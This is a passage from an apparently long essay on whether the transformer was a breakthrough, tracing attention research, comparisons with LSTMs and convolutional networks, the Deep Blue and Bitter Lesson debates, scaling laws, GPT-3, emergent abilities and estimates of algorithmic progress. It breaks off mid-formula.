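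Translation researchers developed attention by another route. Early neural translators used one recurrent network to compress a sentence into a single fixed-length vector and another to write the translation from that vector, which could not hold all the information in a long sentence. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector for every source word instead. Before the model wrote each French word, a small trained network scored all the English words, a softmax turned the scores into weights, and the translator used the weighted sum of the vectors. When the model translated "European Economic Area", the weights jumped ahead to "Area" for the French word "zone", then moved back through "Economic" and "European" for the next two French words.

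"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing short runs of its words with those in a human translation. Adding attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 for systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Moses, a conventional system built from tables of phrases, scored 33.3, although longer training put the attention model slightly ahead of it on sentences without unknown words. Both networks in the attention model were still recurrent.

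Two papers from 2016 applied attention within a single text. *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, by Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata, added it to an LSTM so that the model could look back at earlier words. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* used no recurrence. For each word, it took a softmax-weighted average over the words of the same sentence, with an adjustment for the distance between words, and it could compute all the averages in parallel. This self-attention step was only an optional part of a model for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the paper's four authors, later proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, which started the transformer project.

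### What the 2017 paper added

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) claimed that the transformer was, to their knowledge, the first model for turning one sequence into another that relied entirely on self-attention, without recurrence or convolution. They also introduced dividing the dot products by √d and using several attention heads. Dot-product attention was already in use, and the shortcut connections around each layer came from ResNet. Convolutional translators such as ByteNet and ConvS2S had already made training parallel, but they needed more operations to connect words that were further apart.

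The transformer resembles Henderson and Clark's example of the portable fan, in which familiar parts work together in a new way. That comparison may understate its novelty, because most researchers had treated attention as an aid to a recurrent network, and it was not obvious that a translation system could work without one.

The evidence came from two standard translation tests, English to German and English to French. The table gives compute in operations. An ensemble averages the predictions of several trained models.

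| Model | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Compute, German | Compute, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google's LSTM translator) | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
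| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

"Attention Is All You Need" reports that the base transformer trained for 12 hours on eight graphics cards and the big one for 3.5 days. The abstract's phrase "a small fraction of the training costs" refers to English-to-French translation, where the big model used about a fifth as much compute as the rival that used the least. In English-to-German translation, it used as much as GNMT and more than twice as much as ConvS2S. The base model is better evidence of efficiency in German, where it outscored every rival, including the ensembles, with about a third of the compute of the one that used the least. In French, though, it scored below all of them. Vaswani and colleagues estimated these compute figures by multiplying training time by the number of cards and an assumed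 speed for each.

The team also ran ablations on the German task, experiments that remove or change one component at a time. The base model scored 25.8 on the development sentences. With one attention head instead of eight it scored 24.9, and without dropout 24.6. By this measure, dropout, which AlexNet already used, helped more than multiple heads. Learned position markers did about as well as the sine waves. But no ablation replaced self-attention with recurrence while keeping everything else the same, so the paper could not show how much of the model's lead came from the architecture.

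### How much of the gain came from the architecture?

A month after the transformer paper, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested whether recent improvements on the LSTM were real. The rivals included a recurrent version of Highway Networks and NAS, a design found by an automatic search through thousands of candidates. They gave all the designs the same number of parameters and used an automatic tuner to choose settings such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout, rather than relying on published scores. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

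The old LSTM did best on two of the three datasets, and the designs were almost level on the third. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, the best LSTM with 24 million parameters had a perplexity of 58.3, against 59.7 for NAS and 62.2 for the highway network. A published LSTM of the same size from 2014 had scored 78.4. Three years of better tuning and regularisation (dropout and similar methods that reduce memorising) had therefore helped the LSTM far more than switching to either newer design would have. Melis and colleagues suspected that inventors usually tune their own design harder than the baseline, and thought this was nearly unavoidable.

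They compared recurrent networks only with one another, so their result doesn't apply directly to the transformer. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) compared the two in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They took GNMT, rearranged its LSTM layers and added techniques from the newer systems, including multiple attention heads, layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network to a steady scale) and label smoothing (which trains a model to be slightly less than certain). GNMT's score on the German task rose from 24.67 to 28.49, against 27.94 for the big transformer. On the French task it rose from 38.95 to 41.00, against 40.73. Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, two of the transformer's eight inventors, co-wrote the paper, so it is unlikely to have treated the transformer carelessly.

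This is strong evidence that most of the transformer's lead in quality in 2017 came from techniques that an LSTM could also use. But the training figures show an advantage in speed that the LSTM could not copy. The improved LSTM trained on 32 graphics cards, each processing 30 sentence pairs a second, while the transformer trained on 16, each processing 50. Since the transformer needs slightly more arithmetic for each pair, by these figures it got nearly twice as much arithmetic out of the same chip. A factor of two is modest in a study of translation, but it matters a lot to a company that wants to train a model a thousand times larger, and later experiments found that the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute.

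Most of the transformer modifications tested in a 2021 study made no meaningful difference, although one would expect changes to the architecture to matter if the architecture itself does. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 published modifications in one codebase, on a model with 223 million parameters. After pretraining, the models were trained on question answering, summarisation and other language tasks, and separate runs trained on translation. The modifications that helped were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function (the simple non-linear step inside the ordinary network), or they made the model slower or larger. Others came from the codebase used for the tests. The team asked the developers of 12 techniques to check the code for mistakes. Six replied, and all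 six approved it.

Narang and colleagues offered two explanations. The original design may have been close to the best possible, or the improvements may depend on details of the software and settings in which their inventors found them. The second seems more plausible to me as a general account, because Melis and colleagues had already found this with recurrent networks. However, Narang's team kept the settings fixed for nearly all the variants, which favours the baseline, since people had spent years finding good settings for it.

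Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on larger models. The researchers compared 19 modifications with a standard transformer of 1.2 billion parameters and measured accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They trained the baseline three times with different random starting points to see how much scores vary by chance. Seven modifications fell within that variation, six did worse and six did better. After a correction for testing so many at once, only two of the improvements remained significant. One of these failed in all three training runs at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, raised average accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. It subtracts 1/n from each softmax weight, where n is the number of tokens, and sets any negative result to zero, so tokens with less than an average share get no weight.

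The largest failure came from replacing the softmax with a function that scores each token independently, which raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but cut accuracy by 16 percentage points. So the softmax, which simple fast weights lack, seems to be important in a way that the loss barely reflects. However, these experiments used passages of 1,024 tokens, and many proposed changes to attention are meant for much longer ones.

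Image recognition is the most direct test of whether the transformer is special. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and treat them as tokens, and by the early 2020s they were replacing convolutional networks. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a purely convolutional network that could compete with vision transformers, built from design choices that others had already studied separately. Many researchers still believed that convolutional networks would fall behind transformers given enough data and compute.

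In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained a family of convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core hours on Google's AI chips, and then trained them further on ImageNet. The best network's first guess was correct for 90.4 per cent of images. The same family had reached 86.8 per cent without the extra data. Vision transformers had scored 90.2 per cent with an estimated 120,000 core hours, 90.3 per cent with 130,000 and 90.45 per cent with 280,000. The comparison is approximate because Smith's team estimated the transformers' training times on a newer chip, and its own networks were optimised for that chip. The team concluded that the performance of a "sensibly designed" model depends most on compute and data, provided the model is expressive enough and the training signal passes through it stably.

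Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the same transformer components can handle several kinds of data. This practical advantage may explain more of the transformer's spread than its scores do. A laboratory that has learned to train one architecture well on text can reuse its software and experience for images and sound. Nobody has shown that convolutional networks can match transformers on language at a comparable scale, so the vision result should not be extended to language.

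### Has anything replaced the transformer?

Developers have changed the transformer a good deal since 2017, but the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka finds in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (updated to April 2026) that models from GPT-2 in 2019 to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 are structurally similar. Most of the differences are refinements, such as better ways to mark each token's position and a new activation function. That function was also one of the few changes that helped in Narang's tests.

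One of the larger changes, mixture of experts, replaces the ordinary network after each attention layer with many parallel networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have many more parameters without much more arithmetic per token. According to *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025), one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for any one token. The idea is slightly older than the transformer. In the 2017 comparison, the best single rival on German translation was a mixture-of-experts model by Noam Shazeer and others, and Shazeer then helped invent the transformer.

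Other changes reduce the memory or computation that attention needs but keep its basic lookup. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. Sparse attention compares each query with only some of the earlier tokens. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek uses a form of compressed attention in its V4 model, as Raschka describes in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*.

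State-space models are a more serious alternative because they bring recurrence back. The central memory of an LSTM follows the rule

new memory = r × old memory + i × new input

where the gates r and i depend on the LSTM's previous output. It is this dependence that forces the LSTM to work one step at a time. In state-space models such as Mamba, as Irie and Gershman explain, the gates depend only on the input. Each step then just multiplies the memory by one known number and adds another, and two such steps in a row amount to a single step of the same form. Processors can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and finish 1,000 tokens in about ten rounds. The memory stays the same size however long the text is. The drawback is that there are calculations such a model can't do and a full recurrent network can.

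Linear attention has had a similar revival, based on the fast-weight rule. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber improved the rule in 2021 with DeltaNet, which looks up what the memory already returns for a key and writes only the difference from the new value. A gated version now appears in leading open models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next follows every three such layers with one layer of softmax attention, which Raschka, in *hybrid attention*, explains gives the model regular access to individual earlier tokens. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses the same three-to-one ratio and matches a version with softmax attention throughout. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, instead returned from linear to full attention for its M2 model.

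In such hybrids, the softmax layers do the retrieval, but *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the linear attention layers, which need less compute, help build the query that softmax attention uses for the lookup. This may be why a model can replace most of its softmax layers with little loss in performance.

The widest survey of current designs is *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, by Tan, Shen and colleagues at Alibaba (2026). They traced 59 model releases from 14 families up to September 2026 and compared 11 of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They found that hybrids were becoming more common but no single design was taking over, and that looking up individual stored tokens remained important among the strongest models. The survey depends on what developers publish, and the makers of the leading closed models publish little about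 their architectures.

Nothing has fully replaced the transformer, but whether the hybrids are still transformers is partly a matter of definition. Vaswani and colleagues defined their model by its lack of recurrence, and three quarters of the sequence-processing layers in Qwen3-Next are recurrent. The hybrids can still be trained in parallel, which was the reason for removing recurrence, and they keep softmax attention, which Bahdanau's translation model already used in 2014.

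## Can a gain from more computing power be a breakthrough?

The transformer's clearest advantage over the LSTM in 2017 was that it kept chips busier, which mattered most to people who planned to use a great many of them. In 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½, computer scientists had already argued about whether a gain that comes mainly from more arithmetic should be called a breakthrough.

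### Deep Blue and the charge of brute force

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It lists its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on, forming a tree of possible games. The tree is too large to follow to the end, so the program stops at some depth and scores each position there with a formula called an evaluation function. It then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Suppose move A allows replies worth +3 and −5 to the program, and move B allows replies worth +1 and 0. The program plays B, because the opponent would answer A with the reply worth −5.

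Deep Blue ran on 480 purpose-built chips. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), report in *Deep Blue* that it averaged 126 million positions a second on the longer searches of its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. In three minutes it could examine every line of play to a depth of about 12 ply (a ply is one move by one player), and it followed some forcing lines much further.

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought this a poor way to win. In *AI as Sport* (1997), published in *Science* a month after the match, he complained that chess programmers had given up on what makes human play interesting. People consider only the promising moves, reject a move because a similar one failed a moment ago, and analyse the two sides of the board separately. Early programs had done some of this, but programmers dropped it, "substituting computer power for thought".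 Researchers liked to call chess the fruit fly of AI, a simple subject for studying something larger. McCarthy replied that they had behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies to race. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), the historian Nathan Ensmenger argued similarly that deep search won tournaments but drew researchers away from more general methods and produced little theory.

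The AI researcher Drew McDermott disagreed with part of this complaint. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he answered the many commentators who had said that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the firing of a neuron. If a grandmaster's skill came from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, he wrote, we would call it insight because the grandmaster would not notice the comparing. A computer that did the same would look mechanical. McDermott still thought Deep Blue was hardly intelligent, because it could only play chess. His argument is a good answer to people who think search can't be intelligent, but it doesn't answer McCarthy's objection that nobody had learned much.

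Deep Blue also probably did not win by brute force alone. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, and the machine that won the rematch was only about twice as fast. Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata analyzed the effect of that speed in their half of a joint article, *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997). The program had to consider perhaps four or five moves at each ply, so doubling its speed let it look only a fraction of a ply further ahead. They concluded that most of the improvement came from chess knowledge. The designers' account supports them. After the 1996 defeat, Campbell and colleagues judged the search good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function. It grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, and they set most of the weights by hand. One feature, which they considered critical to Deep Blue's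 win in the second game, gave a rook partial credit for a file that its own side's pawn could clear with a capture.

Over a longer period, speed looks much more important. Deep Thought, an ancestor of Deep Blue, examined about 700,000 positions a second in 1988. Deep Blue was 180 times faster, which Simon and Munakata calculate added between three and four ply to its search. Its victory therefore looks like a result of better knowledge if we compare it with its 1996 version, but largely a result of more computing power if we compare it with Deep Thought.

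### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that McCarthy's side drew the wrong moral from chess. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation worked best in the end. He reasons that available computing power hardly changes over a few years, so the best way to improve a program in that time is to build in what experts know. But the cost of a calculation keeps falling exponentially, and over a slightly longer period a method that can use a thousand times more calculation overtakes one that can't. He names search and learning as two such methods. The lesson is bitter because the researchers whose methods are overtaken have usually put years into their own understanding of chess, speech or vision.

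AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a better example for Sutton than Deep Blue, which had 8,000 hand-made features. Silver and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, gave it only the rules and let it learn by playing against itself on thousands of Google's AI chips. Unlike Deep Blue, it did its heavy computation during training rather than during the match. It beat Stockfish, a leading chess program that still relied on human knowledge, while examining about 60,000 positions a second, roughly a two-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed.

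McCarthy thought that to play Go well, a program would have to divide the board into regions and ignore most legal moves. DeepMind's programs beat the best professionals from 2016 onwards without anyone programming them to divide the board. They did ignore most legal moves, but a neural network had learned from games which ones to ignore. McCarthy was therefore right that a program had to ignore most moves, but wrong to assume that programmers would have to tell it which ones.

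The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that AI still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. Convolutional networks recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture because people designed them to. People also design the specialised chips, and they choose the training data, a choice Brooks considers another way of building in knowledge. He also argued that Sutton's approach was becoming too expensive for all but the largest companies.

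Vision transformers have much less built-in knowledge that objects can appear anywhere in an image than convolutional networks do, yet when Smith's team compared the two on billions of images, they reached similar accuracy with broadly similar amounts of computation. This is close to a test of Brooks's prediction that making a network learn this for itself would raise the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude, and the result counts against it. The built-in knowledge does help on small datasets, which is roughly what Sutton's argument predicts. Brooks's wider point still holds, though, because somebody had to design the vision transformer and collect the images.

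In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argues that an idea can win because it suits the available machines and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled instructions one after another and had to fetch data through a narrow channel to memory. Neural networks mainly need enormous numbers of multiplications that can run side by side, which is what graphics cards do. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that picked out cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics cards. LISP and Prolog, the languages AI researchers learned in the 1980s, also suited logical rules much better than neural networks.

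If Hooker is right, Sutton's history partly reflects which machines people happened to have. Hooker expects this dependence on hardware to grow, because companies now design chips around the calculations of today's networks, and a new chip takes two or three years and tens of millions of dollars to develop. Capsule networks, designed in 2017 to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, whose success encourages chip designs that may hold back rivals such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in several steps. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful, because researchers can create a market for unusual chips by writing software for them early.

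Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. Hooker's argument weakens the claim that the winning methods were the best ones, but it gives more reason to treat the arrival of computing power as an event in its own right. Neural networks had already passed the new-idea test by 1989, and most of what changed afterwards was the hardware.

### Scaling laws

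Sutton's essay contains no formula for how much a given increase in computation should help. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, provided one for language models. The team, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured the loss of each. They found that the loss followed a power law:

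L = (K / C)^a

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and K and a are constants that the team fitted to the results. Multiplying C by ten divides the loss by 10^a, whatever the starting point, so the results form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. When the team split each compute budget between model size and data as well as they could, a was about 0.05. Similar laws held for the number of parameters and training tokens, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095 respectively. Doubling the parameters therefore lowered the loss by about 5 per cent.

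The transformer's shape hardly affected its loss. A network with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. LSTMs with the same number of parameters as transformers predicted tokens near the start of a passage equally well but fell behind on later ones. Kaplan and colleagues compared the two by size rather than speed, so the hardware lottery can't explain this shortfall.

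The power law can't hold for ever, since the loss on ordinary prose never reaches zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore added a floor. They worked at DeepMind and trained more than 400 models, and one of their fits was

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. The other two terms make up the reducible loss: the second is the extra loss from a model that is too small, and the third is the extra loss from too little training. Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a developer who doubles the parameters has to halve the tokens. The best choice balances the two terms, and if developers make that choice at every budget, the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), where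 γ = αβ / (α + β).

If γ is 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, a cut of about 21 per cent. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times the compute. If the floor is 1.4 and the model's loss is 2.4, ten times the compute lowers the loss to about 2.19 and the perplexity from 11 to 9. A thousand times the compute lowers the perplexity to about 6.7.

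A small change in the exponent changes these figures greatly. Hoffmann's fitted values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β give a γ of about 0.15, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 applies to the whole loss, with no irreducible part, and halving that would take about a million times the compute. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the exponents depend on the models and on the method used to estimate them.

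The two teams also disagreed about how to use more compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan's team would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann's team would increase both about 3.2 times. Part of the difference came from the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which developers reduce as training goes on. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its runs. Hoffmann's team argued that measuring the loss partway through such a run makes short training look worse than it is, because a run planned to end there would have lowered its learning rate sooner. Kaplan's models were also much smaller, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

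To test their rule, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher. The best balance between parameters and tokens also depends on the data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, cites later work in which models trained on higher-quality data needed fewer tokens per parameter.

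A scaling law doesn't fit the three tests neatly. The models it describes were familiar, but the law itself was new knowledge, and it changed what companies were willing to build. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan's rule of growing the model faster than the data led directly to models such as GPT-3.

### GPT-3 as the test case

GPT-3 became famous with almost no new architecture. It used the design of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, except that some layers compared each token with only part of the earlier text (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). It had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Training it on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

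GPT-3 attracted attention for the way it could be used. Until then, developers who wanted a language model to do a particular task usually trained it further on thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, a user could write a few examples into the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, then add a fourth English word, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4 per cent with examples in the prompt, compared with a previous record of 68 per cent. In tests of addition, it got every two-digit sum right, about 80 per cent of three-digit sums, and fewer than 10 per cent of five-digit sums. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit sums right.

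GPT-3 was weaker on other tasks. Its English-to-French translations scored 32.6 on BLEU, while the best specialised system scored 45.6. It did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The behaviour was also not wholly new, since GPT-2 could already produce a crude summary if the user typed "TL;DR:" after an article. But there is a large difference between an occasional curiosity and a usable method, and NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, gave the paper a best-paper award even though its result consisted mainly of scale.

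GPT-3, the standard example of what scale can do, wasted a good part of its compute. Under Hoffmann's later rule, it was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Researchers have since estimated how much compute the better rule would have saved, and that saving should count as algorithmic progress.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Scaling laws predict that loss falls smoothly as computing power increases, and OpenAI later forecast GPT-4's loss accurately from much smaller runs. GPT-3's arithmetic scores did not seem to improve smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models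 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations, and then improved sharply. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, did better than chance on the word-meaning test that GPT-3 had failed. Some researchers had suspected that GPT-3's architecture caused the failure, but PaLM's was similar.

If abilities do appear this way, the scale test is much stronger, because a steady improvement in the loss would bring a change in kind. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and the benchmark gives a point only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, scores 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent per digit it scores 33 per cent, and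 at 95 per cent it scores 77 per cent. Steady improvement in accuracy on each digit therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score.

Schaeffer's team checked this by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, and the improvement became gradual. They also used more test questions and found that small models that had seemed to have no ability did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the reported cases of sudden improvement came from two strict ways of scoring. The team also produced sudden "abilities" in image networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

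Strict scoring explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with gradual scoring. Hardly anyone now doubts that the loss falls smoothly, or that strict scores can exaggerate a jump, but there is still no accepted formula for predicting the loss at which a new task will become possible. The strict score is often the one that matters in practice. An accountant, for example, can't use a sum with only four of its five digits correct. A gain can therefore be gradual in the model but sudden for the people who use it, and which of these counts depends on whether we are dating the technology or its usefulness.

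### Bought or invented?

Sceptics object that anyone with enough money could have trained a larger GPT-2, and that the result explains nothing about language or intelligence. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a milder version of the second point in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. He observes that improving performance used to require a better algorithm, and finding one took understanding. Once models kept improving with more data and compute, developers had less need to explain them.

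Nguyen still sees scientific value in scaling laws, which he counts among the few results in deep learning that allow predictions well outside the range of existing experiments. Most celebrated architectures do not offer that. But we also expect a science to explain, and a scaling law predicts the loss of a model ten times larger without explaining why a model with that loss can add numbers. Newton's law of gravity did not explain why masses attract each other either, and few people deny that it was a breakthrough. However, Newton's law applied to both falling apples and the Moon, whereas a scaling law holds only for the kind of model and data that researchers fitted it to.

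The claim that gains from scale were simply bought is weaker, because results also depend on how developers use the computing power. In 2022 Microsoft and Nvidia published a model with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion tokens. By the usual rule, training took about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, nearly one and a half times Chinchilla's total, but Chinchilla still outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

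Running a large model at all is also hard. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the graphics cards OpenAI used held at most 32 gigabytes, so at least 11 cards had to share a single copy. The cards have to keep exchanging results, and they do no useful work while they wait. Adding cards tends to increase the waiting, unless engineers find better ways to divide the calculation and overlap the exchanges.

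Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the usual accounts leave out this engineering work. For example, a company's chips might spend 60 per cent of their capacity on useful arithmetic. If the company doubles its chips and the connections between them become a bottleneck, the figure might fall to 40 per cent, so the company gets only a third more useful arithmetic. If its engineers then bring the figure back to 60 per cent, the company gets the full doubling. An outsider who sees 60 per cent before and after will record a lot of growth in compute and no algorithmic progress.

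Byrnes nevertheless prefers to count this work as compute. The growth in chips has already been counted, so counting the engineering separately would count the same gain twice. He also thinks that such work has a ceiling, because a chip can't be more than 100 per cent busy, though he describes himself as far from an expert on training language models. His method is sensible, but it has little to do with credit, since work counted as compute may still include a real invention.

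Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet and GPT-3 papers, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said scaling appealed to companies because it was a low-risk investment, since adding compute and data to a known recipe would reliably give something better. But the supply of text for pretraining is finite, and Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers.

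Sutskever has a stake in this because his company, Safe Superintelligence, is relying on new ideas to compete with rivals that have far more computing power. His division into an age of research and an age of scaling describes what guided investment better than what researchers did. The age of scaling also produced new ideas, including Hoffmann's rule and the first reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through long intermediate steps. The age of research began with AlexNet, which owed much of its success to its size.

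## How much progress came from better algorithms, and how much from more computing power?

GPT-3 and the models after it benefited from both bigger budgets and better methods. Sutskever's ages of research and scaling don't provide a way to compare the two, so several groups have tried to measure both in training compute, by estimating how much more of it an older method would need to match a newer one. Their estimates vary enormously, partly because some inventions are more useful to developers with more compute.

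### Measuring an invention in compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method over an old one is

compute-equivalent gain = C(old) / C(new)

C(old) is the training compute that the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, and C(new) is what the new method needs to reach the same level. Suppose an LSTM needs 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach a loss of 4 and a transformer needs 2 × 10¹⁸. The transformer's gain is C(old)/C(new), or 3. If the gain is still 3 at a larger budget, a transformer trained with the full 6 × 10¹⁸ operations should perform as well as an LSTM trained with 18 × 10¹⁸, which researchers call the transformer's effective compute.

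Gains from methods multiply gains from compute, so researchers usually compare the two by their logarithms, which add. If a company trains with 1,000 times more compute than before and its methods have become 10 times more efficient, its effective compute has grown 10,000-fold. The base-10 logarithms of the two gains are 3 and 1, so compute accounts for three quarters of the growth on this scale.

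### Estimates from published models

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation it took to train later image-recognition networks to AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient, EfficientNet, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations in each pass. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the trend in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement.

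The 44-fold gain depends on some seemingly minor choices. Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet for 90 passes, but it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62, and counting only those 62 would have given a 30-fold gain. They also lowered the learning rate more smoothly than usual in the newer networks, which often made those networks look two to four times more efficient.

A larger problem is that this method starts from AlexNet's accuracy, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet gained over earlier programs. Hernandez and Brown thought that reaching a capability for the first time might count as an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more, because enlarging an older design to match it would have taken far too much compute. They therefore regarded their estimate as too low. Even so, they multiplied a 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 by a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training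 runs, and got a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for about a fifth of that growth.

The estimated speed of algorithmic progress also depends on the accuracy level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet was halving. When the network's first guess had to be right for 60 per cent of images, close to AlexNet's standard, the compute halved every 7.7 months. At 88 per cent, near the best networks of the time, it appeared to halve every 20 days.

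For language models, the best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected published results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank. Instead of fixing a level of performance, they started from Hoffmann's scaling law, in which the loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the publication date:

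effective D = D × e^(r × years)

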